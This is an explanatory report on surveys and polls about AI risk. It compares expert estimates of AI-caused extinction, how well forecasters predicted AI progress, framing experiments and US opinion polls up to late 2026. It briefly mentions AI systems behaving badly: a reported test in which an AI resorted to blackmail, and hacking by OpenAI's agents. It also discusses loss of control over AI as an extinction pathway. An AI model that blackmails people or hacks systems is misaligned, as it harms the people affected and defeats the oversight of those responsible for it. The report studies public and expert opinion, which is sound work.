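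Experts were less enthusiastic about the companies, and about 55% had little or no confidence that American companies would develop and use AI responsibly, close to the public's 59%. Majorities of both groups worried more that the government would regulate AI too little than too much. Experts were also more pessimistic than the public about at least one job, truck driving, where 62% expected fewer drivers, compared with 33% of the public.

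Experts may be more hopeful because they know more, because AI has been good for their careers, or because hopeful people choose to work on it. Pew's survey can't separate these explanations. Its result also depends on how many men and women answered, since 63% of male experts expected AI to have a positive effect on the country, compared with 36% of female experts. With equal numbers of men and women, the overall figure would have been about 50%.

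The size of the gap depends even more on which members of the public take part. The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) regularly surveys AI scientists, industry leaders, economists and policy researchers, along with members of the public and superforecasters (people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments). *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), from the same institute, reports that 57.5% of the experts expected AI to have a positive effect on the US over 20 years, almost the same as in Pew's survey, but that 42% of the public did too, more than twice Pew's figure. Opinion may have changed in the year and a half between the surveys, though most other polls give little sign that Americans were warming to AI. People who agree to fill in long surveys about technology are probably also more interested in it than most.

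In a 2025 panel report, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, asked researchers whether the public's perception of AI's abilities matches reality, and 79% of those who answered said it does not. Only about a third of the 475 people surveyed chose to answer questions on this subject. In the same survey, 76% thought scaling up current methods was unlikely to produce artificial general intelligence. Both results predate the mathematical proofs of 2026, and respondents may have changed their views since.

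In a survey of 2,352 AI scientists by Luye Bao and colleagues, 41% saw both high risks and high benefits, about twice the share among the public. *The AI Doc* gave most of its time to people who stressed either the risks or the benefits.

### What researchers say about extinction

The most quoted estimates date from October 2023 and are now best treated as historical. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports the answers of 2,778 researchers who had published at six leading conferences and journals. The research group AI Impacts ran the survey and randomly gave each respondent one of three versions of a question about extinction.

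In the simplest version of the question, respondents estimated how likely future advances in AI were to cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 5% and the mean was 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). Nearly all respondents answered a separate question about how good or bad the long-run result would be if AI one day did every task better and more cheaply than people. About 58% gave "extremely bad" outcomes such as extinction at least a 5% chance, and 38% gave them at least a 10% chance.

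Of these researchers, 68% thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones. Almost half of that group still gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance.

The 3% figure, which Nature reported in April 2026, comes from a University College London survey published in *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026). In June and July 2024, the team asked researchers, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" They read 3,718 written answers and sorted them into 51 categories. Malicious use came first with 10.6%, followed by misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and jobs (7.1%). Existential risk came sixteenth with 3.4%, or about 126 people. Most of the researchers (87%) thought the benefits of AI outweighed or balanced the risks.

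The share of answers about existential risk depends a good deal on how the team drew the categories. Another 4.0% of answers were about alignment and control, and smaller groups named superintelligent or sentient systems (2.0%), unspecified safety fears (1.6%) and human disempowerment (1.0%). Together with existential risk, these make up as much as 12% of answers, which would rank them above malicious use. The true total may be lower because some answers fell into more than one category, and not everyone who mentioned safety was thinking of catastrophe. In *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, Karanam, who sorted most of the answers, thinks they clearly contradict the headlines about extinction but says the 3% figure for existential risk "doesn't tell the full story".

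### How both results can be true

Imagine 100 researchers whose answers match both surveys. Thirty-eight give an extremely bad outcome at least a 10% chance, 20 give it between 5% and 10%, and 42 give it less than 5%. Asked for their greatest worry, three name extinction. Even if all three are among the 38, the other 35 see a substantial danger and still name something else. A researcher who gives extinction a 5% chance but considers a flood of fake videos certain could reasonably name the videos.

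AI Impacts found something similar in its own survey. It asked how much concern 11 dangers deserved, and respondents ranked false information first, with 86% saying it deserved substantial or extreme concern. The two surveys therefore agree more than the headlines suggest, although they polled different people in different years.

The 5% estimate still seems a little inconsistent with how researchers rank dangers. A 5% chance of killing 8 billion people amounts to 400 million expected deaths, so a ranking by expected deaths would have to put extinction near the top. Perhaps most researchers worry about what is close and likely, as most people do, or aren't very confident in the 5%. Some may also have had outcomes other than extinction in mind. In *FAQ*, her reply to critics of the AI Impacts survey, Grace accepts that the questions leave this unclear and that calling the results a "risk of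 extinction" can mislead.

### Median and mean

The median is the answer in the middle when all the answers are in order, and the mean is their total divided by the number of people. They can be far apart when a few people give very high answers. For example, suppose five researchers answer 0%, 1%, 5%, 10% and 65%. Their median is 5%, and their mean is:

(0 + 1 + 5 + 10 + 65) ÷ 5 = 16.2%

The median and mean in this example match those from AI Impacts' simplest question. A reporter who says that "the average AI researcher" sees a 16% chance of extinction or something as bad is reporting the mean correctly, but four of the five researchers in this example gave a lower number. The median describes a typical researcher better. But it doesn't show that one of the five thinks disaster is more likely than not, so it is best to report the median with some idea of the spread.

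### Who answers

About 15% of the researchers whom AI Impacts contacted took part. Based on their answers alone, the share of all the researchers contacted who see at least a 5% chance of an extremely bad outcome could be anywhere from 9% (if none of the other 85% do) to 94% (if they all do).

Three facts make the extremes unlikely. The invitation described the subject only as the future of AI progress, so worried researchers had no obvious reason to reply more often than others. AI Impacts paid participants, which attracts people who don't care much about the topic. The strongest evidence is that respondents who had given little or no thought to the effects of smarter-than-human machines had the same median of 5%. This also means that many of the 2,778 experts were giving a first impression.

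AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) found that authors with more than 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to take part as the average person contacted. This probably did not distort the result much, because seniority made little difference to the answers about extremely bad outcomes.

The London team's survey had a lower response rate. The team invited 99,516 authors of AI papers and reports a response rate of 7.6%, which counts everyone who started the survey. Only 5.3% finished, and the team analysed 4,260 responses, 4.3% of those invited. O'Donovan and colleagues accept that people who reply to such a survey are unlikely to be perfectly representative.

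Each team also criticises the other's approach. Grace thinks the London survey did too little to find out how people who ignored it differed from those who answered. O'Donovan and colleagues object that AI Impacts treated researchers as if they had special knowledge of the future, and note that it focuses on existential risk. Both objections are fair. Not knowing how well the sample represents researchers makes it harder to trust the percentage who hold a view, and the probabilities they give are less reliable if they have little special knowledge of the future.

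People who choose to attend an event about AI risk give much higher numbers. At a public event at Harvard, the audience answered a version of AI Impacts' question before the speakers began, and the median was between 40% and 60%. A programme that polled its own studio audience could get a similarly high number, but it would be very weak evidence of informed opinion.

None of these samples represents the staff of the leading AI companies. In the London survey, 77% of respondents worked at universities or research organisations. Jacob Coxon's claim about what people building AI believe concerned a much smaller group, and no survey described here can confirm or refute it.

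### How wording changes the answer

AI Impacts asked one group about extinction caused by AI in general, and another about extinction caused by people's inability to control AI. Loss of control is one way AI could cause extinction, so the second outcome can't be more likely than the first. Yet the median was 5% for AI in general and 10% for loss of control. Mentioning a cause may have made the disaster easier to imagine. But the groups' answers differed only slightly, with 47% of the first group and 51% of the second giving at least 10%. Many people answer in round numbers, so a few of them can move the median from 5% to 10%.

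Forecasts of dates are even more sensitive to wording. When AI Impacts asked when machines would be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than people, the combined forecast gave a 50% chance by 2047. When it asked the same about every *occupation*, the date was 2116. An occupation is made up of tasks, so the two should arrive at about the same time. A reporter could truthfully attribute either date to AI researchers.

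Another experiment produced a much larger difference. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel” survey* (2025), a forum post, describes a 2023 study that asked about human extinction by 2100 in two ways. People who answered in percentages gave a median of 5%. Others answered in the form "1 in X" after seeing examples such as the chance of being struck by lightning, and their median was about 1 in 15 million, which is 750,000 times smaller. Grace replies that researchers who meant a tiny number would have entered 0% or 1% rather than 5%. This is a good argument that 5% isn't only a slip, but it doesn't show that anyone has a stable figure in mind.

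Organisations can also make mistakes when they write up their results. LEAP asked experts what share of the panel would eventually say that AI progress up to 2030 most resembled a "rapid" scenario. The average answer was 23%, and the institute first reported this as the probability of rapid progress. But an expert who was certain that progress would be slow would still have answered 25% if they expected a quarter of the panel to choose "rapid". According to a comment on *Introducing LEAP* (2025), the institute corrected the report in November 2025 after readers objected.

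### Newer panels

In May and June 2026, LEAP again asked experts about the chance of a catastrophe in which AI directly causes the deaths of more than 10% of the world's population within a five-year period. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports that the median expert put this chance at 1% by 2050 and 2% by 2100 if AI progressed slowly up to 2030, and at 5% and 10% if it progressed rapidly. Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) gives the median estimates without either assumption as 0.3% by 2030 and 2% by 2050.

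A different panel's estimates sound far more alarming, but they include much smaller catastrophes. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) is a Delphi study, in which experts answer the same questions over several rounds. In late 2025, its 272 experts judged that 18 of 24 AI risks each had more than a 10% chance of leading to a catastrophe within five years if nothing changed. The study's examples of a catastrophe were a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. Hurricane Katrina did more than $100 billion of damage, and a million deaths is far below 10% of the world's population, which is over 800 million people.

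| Who answered | Event | Period | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 (Grace and colleagues) | Extinction or equally bad disempowerment because of AI | No limit | 5% |
| The same survey, other respondents | The same, through loss of control | No limit | 10% |
| AI, nuclear and biological risk experts, 2022 | Extinction because of AI | By 2100 | 2% to 3% |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | Extinction because of AI | By 2100 | 0.38% |
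| LEAP experts, 2026 (Forecasting Research Institute) | AI catastrophe killing over 10% of people | By 2050 | 2% |
| LEAP experts, 2026, if progress is rapid (Forecasting Research Institute) | The same | By 2100 | 10% |
| LEAP experts, 2026 (Forecasting Research Institute) | AI event killing at least 50 people or costing $100 billion | By 2050 | 62% |

Differences in definition explain much of this range, but perhaps not all of it. LEAP's experts gave a one-in-four chance that the smaller disaster in the last row, if it came at all, would come by 2031. That makes the chance by 2031 roughly 0.62 × 0.25, or 16%. In the Delphi study, 18 separate risks each had more than a 10% chance within about the same period. If they were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be:

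1 − 0.9^18 ≈ 0.85, or 85%

The risks are certainly not independent, since one incident could involve several of them, so the true figure implied by the study could be only a little above 10%. Still, the Delphi experts were probably the more worried group, even about losses of the same size.

Some individual researchers give much higher estimates than any of these medians. Klainerman (2026), in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, collected some of the estimates that followed Coxon's resignation. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put the chance of extinction at about 50% without giving a period. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly put it at 70% within three years if governments did not regulate AI and companies did not agree to slow down. Both are expert opinions, but they are far from representative of the field.

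### How well experts forecast AI

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 superforecasters and specialists for a tournament, and by 2025 the answers to 38 of its 172 questions were known. Both groups had underestimated AI progress. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, by 2025, while specialists gave it 8.6%. AI systems reached that level in July 2025. Across that question and three standard AI tests, superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and specialists had given them 24.6%.

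The same forecasters overestimated progress in climate technology. The median superforecaster expected machines to remove 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and the specialists expected 0.60 million, but the actual amount was 0.01 million. So they did not underestimate every technology, and they may have assumed that software and industrial plants improve at more similar rates than they do.

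AI researchers have also been too optimistic about how soon AI would advance. In 2016 AI Impacts asked researchers when AI would be able to do 18 tasks. By 2023, researchers expected 15 of those tasks, and the automation of truck drivers, surgeons and shop assistants, to come later than they had before. Revising a date doesn't prove that the first one was wrong, but it shows that researchers had come to think so. The history of robotaxis fits this pattern of over-optimism better than the history of AI in mathematics does.

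AI's progress in mathematics continued to surprise experts after the Olympiad. In 2025, LEAP's median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve or help solve a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040, according to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025). These are famous mathematics problems, including the Riemann hypothesis and the Navier–Stokes question, and each carries a $1 million prize. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) notes that a quarter of the experts gave only 30%, while another quarter gave 81%.

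OpenAI published its Navier–Stokes proof about a year later. That doesn't make a 60% forecast wrong, but 60% spread evenly over 15 years would be only 4% a year. The experts were fairly good at judging whether it would happen but poor at judging when. Company leaders have made the opposite mistake by promising things too soon.

AI has also progressed faster than experts forecast, even over a few weeks. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, estimates the longest software task that a model completes 80% of the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. In spring 2026, LEAP's median expert predicted that the record would rise from 1.5 hours when the survey opened to 3.4 hours by the end of the year. Before the survey closed, METR had published an estimate of 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos.

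Some groups have done better. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that forecasts for 2025 were close on most tests, but about 20 percentage points too low on Cybench, which measures hacking skills. Most of these forecasters had some experience working on or studying AI, and half expected machines to outperform people at everything by 2030. Three-quarters put the chance that this would lead to something like extinction above 10%.

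In the 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute found almost no relationship between participants' accuracy on short-term questions and their estimates of long-term risk. This gives little support to the idea that people who expect catastrophe deserve more trust because they foresaw AI's progress. Underestimating AI's performance on a maths test is some evidence of a forecaster's view of AI's abilities, but much weaker evidence of their view on whether people would keep control of a very capable system.

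In the tournament, the median of all participants' forecasts was much more accurate than a typical individual's, although a simple formula that extended existing trends did at least as well. A single guest on a news programme, however brilliant, is therefore a poor substitute for a survey. But a median can't correct a mistake that nearly everyone makes, such as the one most forecasters made about mathematics.

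### The disagreement in November 2026

As of May 2026, LEAP's experts thought AI would most likely be as important by 2040 as electricity was in its century, and they gave a higher probability than nine months earlier to its being even more important. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence existed and, if that happened, expected it in 2050. To qualify, AI would have to outperform nearly all professionals at almost all of their desk work, at no more than five times the cost of employing them.

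The experts answered before AI settled two Millennium Prize Problems, and some observers have since moved their forecasts earlier. On 13 November Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers on a popular podcast, published *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*. Earlier in the year he thought superintelligence was most of a decade away. He now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030.

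Ege Erdil, an AI researcher, expected progress to take longer in a debate that Patel published two weeks later, *AI researchers debate what we should do next*. Erdil gave about a 20% chance that AI would improve itself rapidly enough to surpass every human expert before 2029, and his median date for full automation was 2040. He was the cautious one in this debate, but his date is still ten years earlier than the LEAP median for a milestone that sounds easier to reach.

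Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan think such dates matter less than what people do with the technology. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), they accept that AI is transformative and will keep improving quickly, and they take the automation of AI research seriously. But they argue that the pace of its effects will depend mainly on how fast people and organisations change. They also see a growing gap between AI's performance on checkable tasks and on open-ended ones.

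Much of this disagreement is about how far mathematics resembles other work. A computer can check a proof immediately, so an AI system can try thousands of approaches and learn from the ones that succeed. AI research has some of this advantage, because a researcher can measure whether a new model scores higher, but large experiments take time and expensive computers. A company deciding whether to enter a new market may wait years for the result and still not know whether it chose well. If Patel is right, AI will become very good at such decisions anyway. If the gap that Kapoor and his co-authors describe persists, a system that can prove famous theorems could still need close supervision in an ordinary office.

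Patel could be right about AI's ability and the other three about its effects, since hospitals and courts may take many years to reorganise around even a superhuman system. Such a delay would be harder to believe if AI also ran those organisations. Erdil's forecast is the easiest of the three to check because he gave a probability and a date, although one outcome can't show whether 20% was right.

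### What a broadcaster can say

The claim "Experts think AI could kill us all" is true of many experts, because "could" covers anything from a 1% chance to a 70% one. The claim "Only 3% of AI scientists worry about extinction" is false, because the survey asked researchers only for their biggest worry. An anchor could report both results accurately in under 30 seconds: "In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, half put the chance of AI causing human extinction, or something equally bad, at 5% or more. When another survey asked researchers for their biggest worry, about 3% named extinction. Most expect AI to do at least as much good as harm."

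Up to half of the researchers surveyed in 2023 gave at least a 10% chance to a catastrophe similar to the one Evan Hubinger described, so he is not unusual in thinking the danger that large. But his deadline is unusually short. He gave more than 10% for the next ten years, while LEAP's median expert gave 2% for a less complete catastrophe over the next 24 years.

Three of the four guests on CBS's *Sunday Morning* feared AI, which exaggerates how common serious worry is among researchers, though by less than the 3% figure would suggest. Two guests on each side would have been closer to the answers about a 10% risk, as long as the programme did not present the imminent deadlines as typical.

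Experts disagree by decades about timing, and saying so is more accurate than giving any single year. Broadcasters have as much expert opinion to report on AI's benefits as on its dangers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* describes forecasts that rapid progress could add ten years to life expectancy and prevent over a million deaths from disease. Reports of those forecasts, like reports of the frightening ones, need to state who made them, when, and on what assumption.

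Broadcasters also need to say which experts they mean. In June 2026 a Nature survey found that 48% of 1,907 scientists felt negative about AI, according to Daily Caller News Foundation's *Scientists Feel Super Negative About AI, New Poll Finds*. The survey covered scientists in general, and it is good evidence of how researchers feel about having AI in their own work. An anchor who shortened this to "half of scientists are against AI" might lead viewers to think that the scientists surveyed were the people who build AI.

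## What coverage does to viewers' beliefs

A poll taken after a documentary about AI can't show whether it changed viewers' beliefs, because people who choose to watch differ from people who don't, and both groups hear other news in the same week. Researchers therefore run experiments in which they assign people at random to read or watch different things and then ask everyone the same questions. A difference too large to be chance must come from what people saw. Only 12.4% of the 251 studies of attitudes to AI that Biały and colleagues reviewed used survey experiments, and the most relevant experiments used text and still pictures, not television.

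### Whether talk of extinction distracts people

Emily Bender and other critics say that warnings about extinction draw attention away from the harm AI already does. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested this claim in three online experiments in February, May and June 2024. The experiments included 10,800 people, 1,500 of them British and the rest American. Some participants read five headlines and opening lines about AI causing a catastrophe. Others read about present harms or about benefits, and a control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of *The New York Times*, so that the groups would see different content in the same style.

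The catastrophe headlines made people more worried that AI could cause a catastrophe. In February, they raised the average rating of AI's capability to do so by 0.28 on a scale from 1 to 5, equivalent to 28 in every 100 people moving up one point and the rest not changing their rating. In June, the rise was 0.25.

If the critics are right, the same headlines should have lowered people's ratings of present harms. The table's last column gives the probability, corrected for the number of tests, of a difference at least this large if the headlines had no effect.

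| Rating of present harms | Experiment | Scale | Effect of catastrophe headlines | Corrected probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | February | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | Below 0.01 |
| Capability | June | 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Capability | June | 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood | May | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood | June | 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact if it happened | May | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
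| Impact if it happened | June | 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

Only one of the seven ratings fell, and it did not fall again in the larger June experiment. The correction for multiple testing matters because Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance. At the usual significance threshold of 0.05, about three (69 × 0.05 = 3.45) would appear to be supported even if no headline had any effect. Participants in every group thought AI was more likely to cause present harms than a catastrophe.

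So the headlines did not consistently distract readers, at least in the minutes after they read them. The critics could still be right about distraction in newsrooms and legislatures, which an experiment on readers can't measure. A participant can rate both dangers highly, but a half-hour newscast that spends six minutes on extinction has six fewer minutes for biased software or fraud.

### How far a frame moves opinion

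*Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI* (Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues, 2021) tested hopeful and frightening descriptions of AI on a representative sample of 1,936 American adults in March 2020. Everyone read a definition of AI. One group also read that AI can "make people safer, improve lives, and solve many of the world's problems". A second group read that it "brings many dangers, will disrupt lives, and could spell the end of humanity". A third group read both sentences, and a control group read only the definition.

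People who read the hopeful sentence supported AI more than people who read the frightening one, but only by 0.18 points on a scale from 0 to 4, or 0.17 standard deviations. If you picked one person at random from each group, the one who read the hopeful sentence would be more favourable to AI about 55% of the time, slightly more often than chance. Neither group differed reliably from the control group. Support among people who read both sentences fell between the levels in the hopeful and frightening groups.

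The researchers also showed some people pictures of ordinary voice assistants, friendly robots, or film villains such as the Terminator. The pictures made no clear difference on their own, but they did when combined with the words. Average support ranged from 2.70 among people who saw the hopeful sentence with voice assistants to 2.22 among those who saw the frightening sentence with film villains. Comparing the highest and lowest of 16 groups exaggerates the effect, because chance alone would spread the averages out somewhat. Still, showing footage of killer robots during a warning about AI will probably add to the fear.

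Longer messages seem to have larger effects. In May 2024, researchers gave Americans mock news articles of about 400 words on how AI could affect jobs, health care, schools and other areas. Some read about the benefits and others about the risks. Compared with a control group, readers of the hopeful article rated AI's future effects 0.40 points higher on a seven-point scale, and readers of the worrying article rated them 0.80 points lower. The worrying article also reduced trust in science and increased support for federal regulation, while the hopeful one changed neither.

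The researchers in that experiment removed anyone who spent less than 30 seconds on an article, but people in the control group had no article to skip. The remaining readers may therefore have been more patient or more interested than the control group. Comparing the two articles with each other is safer, and gives a difference of 1.2 points, much larger than the effect of a single sentence.

An hour of television contains far more than 400 words, but viewers look at their phones, hear other opinions and forget what they saw. Surveys that follow the same people over time can pick up slower changes. *Media Use, Interpersonal Communication, and Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence* (Brewer, Bingaman and Paintsil, 2022) found that people's use of technology news predicted how their support for AI changed. But the news may not have caused the change, because people who are becoming interested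 in AI may also start reading more about it.

### Messages that people say would make them act

Viewers can accept a warning without acting on it. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) wanted to know which warnings would lead Americans to sign a petition or contact a representative. In October 2025 they tested 18 messages, three on each of six themes, on 1,063 people. Each person saw four messages at a time, picked the most and least compelling, and repeated this 15 times with different sets.

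Messages about jobs scored highest on average, and messages about children also did well. Messages about existential risk scored lowest overall, and lowest or second lowest in most age groups and other subgroups. The researchers were probably not hoping for this, since they write that early warnings of mortal danger had moved them to act.

The method only ranks messages against one another, so one theme has to come last even if all six would work. Nobody checked whether people later signed or wrote anything. Each theme had only three messages, so a single bad one can change the result. A sentence about an AI therapist that made someone doubt reality lowered the score for mental health.

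Less than a year later, Coxon's warning about extinction drew a large audience and calls for regulation, which is hard to reconcile with the conclusion that the theme can't engage the public. But his warning came from an insider whose colleagues agreed with him, while the messages in the test were anonymous sentences. People may respond to who is speaking as much as to the subject.

### An hour at Harvard

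The closest thing to a test of a televised special was a live event at Harvard on 11 March 2026, where Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke about the book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. He talked for about 13 minutes, then discussed the argument for 35 minutes with Greg Kestin of Harvard's physics department, who raised objections. The audience asked questions for another 13 minutes. Soares and Kestin surveyed the audience before and after the event and reported the results in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*.

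In answer to AI Impacts' question, attendees estimated the chance of extinction if the companies went largely unimpeded, choosing one of seven ranges. Among the 89 people who completed both surveys, the median answer rose from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range.

The median makes the change look larger than it was for most people, because a few changed answers were enough to push it into the next range. Fifty-four of the 89 people gave the same answer both times, 29 gave a higher one and six gave a lower one. The average rise was six percentage points.

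Newcomers changed their estimates the most. Of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. Their confidence in their answers also rose more than any other group's. Of ten self-described experts, none raised their estimates and two lowered them. The groups had given similar estimates beforehand, so the newcomers did not rise more because they started lower. This suggests that a programme for beginners could have more influence than one for people who follow AI, though 15 people are too few to say how much.

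The audience had chosen to attend an evening talk about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, so it was already unusually receptive. Before Soares spoke, 93% agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, compared with 70% of voters in a 2023 national poll. A general television audience might have been indifferent or changed the channel.

A bigger problem is the lack of a control group of similar people who answered twice but heard no talk. Without one, nobody can separate the effect of Soares's arguments from the effects of answering the same question again or sitting among people who seemed convinced. Anonymous answers reduce that social pressure but don't remove it. In addition, forty people completed only the first survey. If those who found the talk unconvincing were more likely to leave early, the results exaggerate its effect.

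Even a perfect experiment would show only that people's estimates of AI risk rose, not that they became more accurate, because a persuasive talk can make people more confident even as their views become less accurate.

### Polls before and after September 2026

Soon after Coxon resigned, several polls seemed to show a new level of alarm about AI. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reported a Politico poll in which nearly two-thirds of respondents saw at least a moderate risk of AI destroying humanity. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reported that most Americans worried about AI acting on its own to harm people. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 73% were concerned about a threat to human survival.

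These results show a change only if someone had asked the same questions before. YouGov asked Americans in April 2023 how worried they were that AI would end the human race, and asked again three years later (YouGov, 2026). It returned to the subject in September 2026 in *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* and, with *The Economist*, in *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (YouGov, 2026). Jain's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) describes a poll of voters that the magazine *The Argument* had run in early summer.

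| Poll | What people answered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| YouGov, early April 2023 | How concerned they were "about the possibility that AI will cause the end of the human race" | 19% very, 27% somewhat |
| YouGov, 7–11 April 2023 | Almost the same question, in a different context | 18% very, 28% somewhat |
| YouGov, 31 March–2 April 2026 | The same question as in early April 2023 | 18% very, 27% somewhat |
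| The Argument (reported by Jain), 29 May–3 June 2026 | Whether humanity was likely to go extinct because of AI | 27% likely |
| Politico (reported by The Express Tribune), 13–15 September 2026 | How great the risk was that advanced AI could destroy humanity | 17% "almost certain", 20% significant, 26% moderate |
| CBS News, published 18 September 2026 | Whether they worried that AI would act on its own to harm people | Most did |
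| *The Economist* and YouGov, 18–21 September 2026 | How serious the risks of AI were | "Very serious" for 53% of Democrats, 45% of Independents, 29% of Republicans |
| YouGov, September 2026 | Whether they were concerned about AI causing the end of humanity | 61% of liberals, 44% of conservatives |
| Quinnipiac University Poll, published 30 September 2026 | How concerned they were that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival" | 38% very, 35% somewhat |

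Only YouGov's questions about the end of humanity can be fairly compared over time. In both April 2023 polls, 46% of Americans were concerned, and three years later 45% were. In between, Hinton appeared on *60 Minutes*, Winfrey presented her special, Anderson Cooper reported on the blackmail test and *The AI Doc* opened in cinemas. The national figure showed no lasting rise. Individual programmes may still have changed minds, either by worrying some viewers while others lost interest, or by sustaining worry that would otherwise have faded.

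The second of the two April 2023 polls tested whether the wording of the first had caused such a high number. In the first, 20,810 adults answered the question straight after one that mentioned "profound risks to society and humanity", and some people objected that this would suggest the idea to respondents. For the second, YouGov dropped the earlier questions, asked about eight other possible causes of extinction, and let people say it was impossible for AI to end humanity. Ten per cent said it was impossible, but the share concerned stayed at 46%.

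In the same poll, YouGov randomly asked each person one of three questions about a six-month pause in some AI development. Support for the pause was 57% among people asked a plain question, 61% among those whose question mentioned the technology leaders who wanted a pause, and 60% among those whose question also mentioned the leaders' critics.

This is good evidence that those particular changes made little difference, but other changes in wording can matter. In the same poll, 43% were concerned about the end of humanity from any cause, while 66% were concerned about nuclear weapons causing it. Concern about extinction from any cause should be at least as high as concern about one cause, so naming a cause must have affected the answers.

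### Comparisons that mix different questions

It would be easy to put YouGov's 45% in April beside Quinnipiac's 73% in September and report that fear had jumped by 28 points. Part of that gap comes from people who had no opinion. In April, 18% told YouGov that they weren't sure, while only about 2% gave Quinnipiac University Poll no answer. Leaving them out gives:

YouGov: 45 ÷ (45 + 38) ≈ 54%

Quinnipiac: 73 ÷ (73 + 25) ≈ 74%

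That reduces the gap to about 20 points. The wording probably explains some of the rest, since "could potentially threaten" is a much weaker claim than "will cause the end". The news in September may explain some too, but nobody can tell how much by comparing different questions put to different samples.

Poll questions that use "concerned", "likely" and "some risk" also measure different things. Someone who gives AI a 5% chance of wiping out humanity could truthfully tell YouGov that they are very concerned, tell Politico that the risk is moderate, and tell The Argument that extinction is unlikely. Public opinion could therefore have stayed the same between the 27% result in June and the two-thirds result in September.

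The headline of Landymore (2026), *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*, exaggerates Politico's result. Respondents described the size of the risk, not how frightened they felt. The 63% majority also includes the 26% who called the risk moderate, and without them the figure falls to 37%.

Answers to policy questions depend just as much on the options offered. When Politico asked people to choose between pausing AI development and continuing it, 48% preferred pausing and 31% preferred continuing. Quinnipiac University Poll offered slowing down as a separate choice, and 47% chose it, while 30% wanted to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety. CBS News also found that Americans wanted to slow AI but not stop it. An anchor could use these polls to report either that nearly half of Americans want to pause AI or that fewer than a third want to stop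 it.

### What changed in September

The clearest change is a growing political divide. In 2023, 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives told YouGov they were concerned about AI ending humanity. By September 2026, the share had risen to 61% among liberals but had hardly changed among conservatives.

Much of that rise probably came after April 2026. If about a quarter of adults are liberals, an increase of 19 points among them would raise the national figure by:

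19 × 0.25 ≈ 5 points

The April poll shows no such increase, although its margin of error was nearly four points and other groups could have become less worried. But the months between April and September also included the hacking by OpenAI's agents and growing anger about data centers, and the polls can't separate the effects of these from the effect of the coverage of Coxon.

People often take their view of an unfamiliar issue from politicians they trust, and most of the politicians who responded to Coxon by calling for regulation were Democrats. Trump posted that the danger was a hoax on 14 September, while Politico's pollsters were still collecting answers. The news may have raised conservatives' concern while his post lowered it. Even so, 60% of Trump's voters told Politico they saw at least a moderate risk, compared with 70% of Kamala Harris's voters, so the two parties' voters are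 less divided over whether a danger exists than politicians in Washington appear to be.

Broader opinions of AI changed less. In September, 53% of Americans told the Quinnipiac University Poll that AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives, about the same as in March. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) reports that the share who think AI does more harm than good fell from 40% in 2023 to 31% in 2025, then rose to 39% in 2026. Opinion has therefore turned sharply against AI since 2025 but is almost unchanged since 2023. Neither poll's question mentions catastrophe, so neither is a good measure of beliefs about catastrophic risk.

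After coverage of company leaders' warnings, about half of Politico's respondents thought AI leaders who said the technology could kill humanity meant it, while 26% thought they were marketing their products. But in a Quinnipiac University poll, 74% said they had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies.

### Why belief and priority come apart

The Argument's poll of 3,008 registered voters found a striking gap between what people believe about AI and what they want politicians to deal with. While 27% thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, only 6% put AI among their two most important issues. A quarter of all voters held the belief without giving it priority. That leaves about two in every 100 voters who did both:

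2 ÷ 27 ≈ 7%

Voters who expected extinction were therefore hardly more likely to put AI near the top of their list than voters in general.

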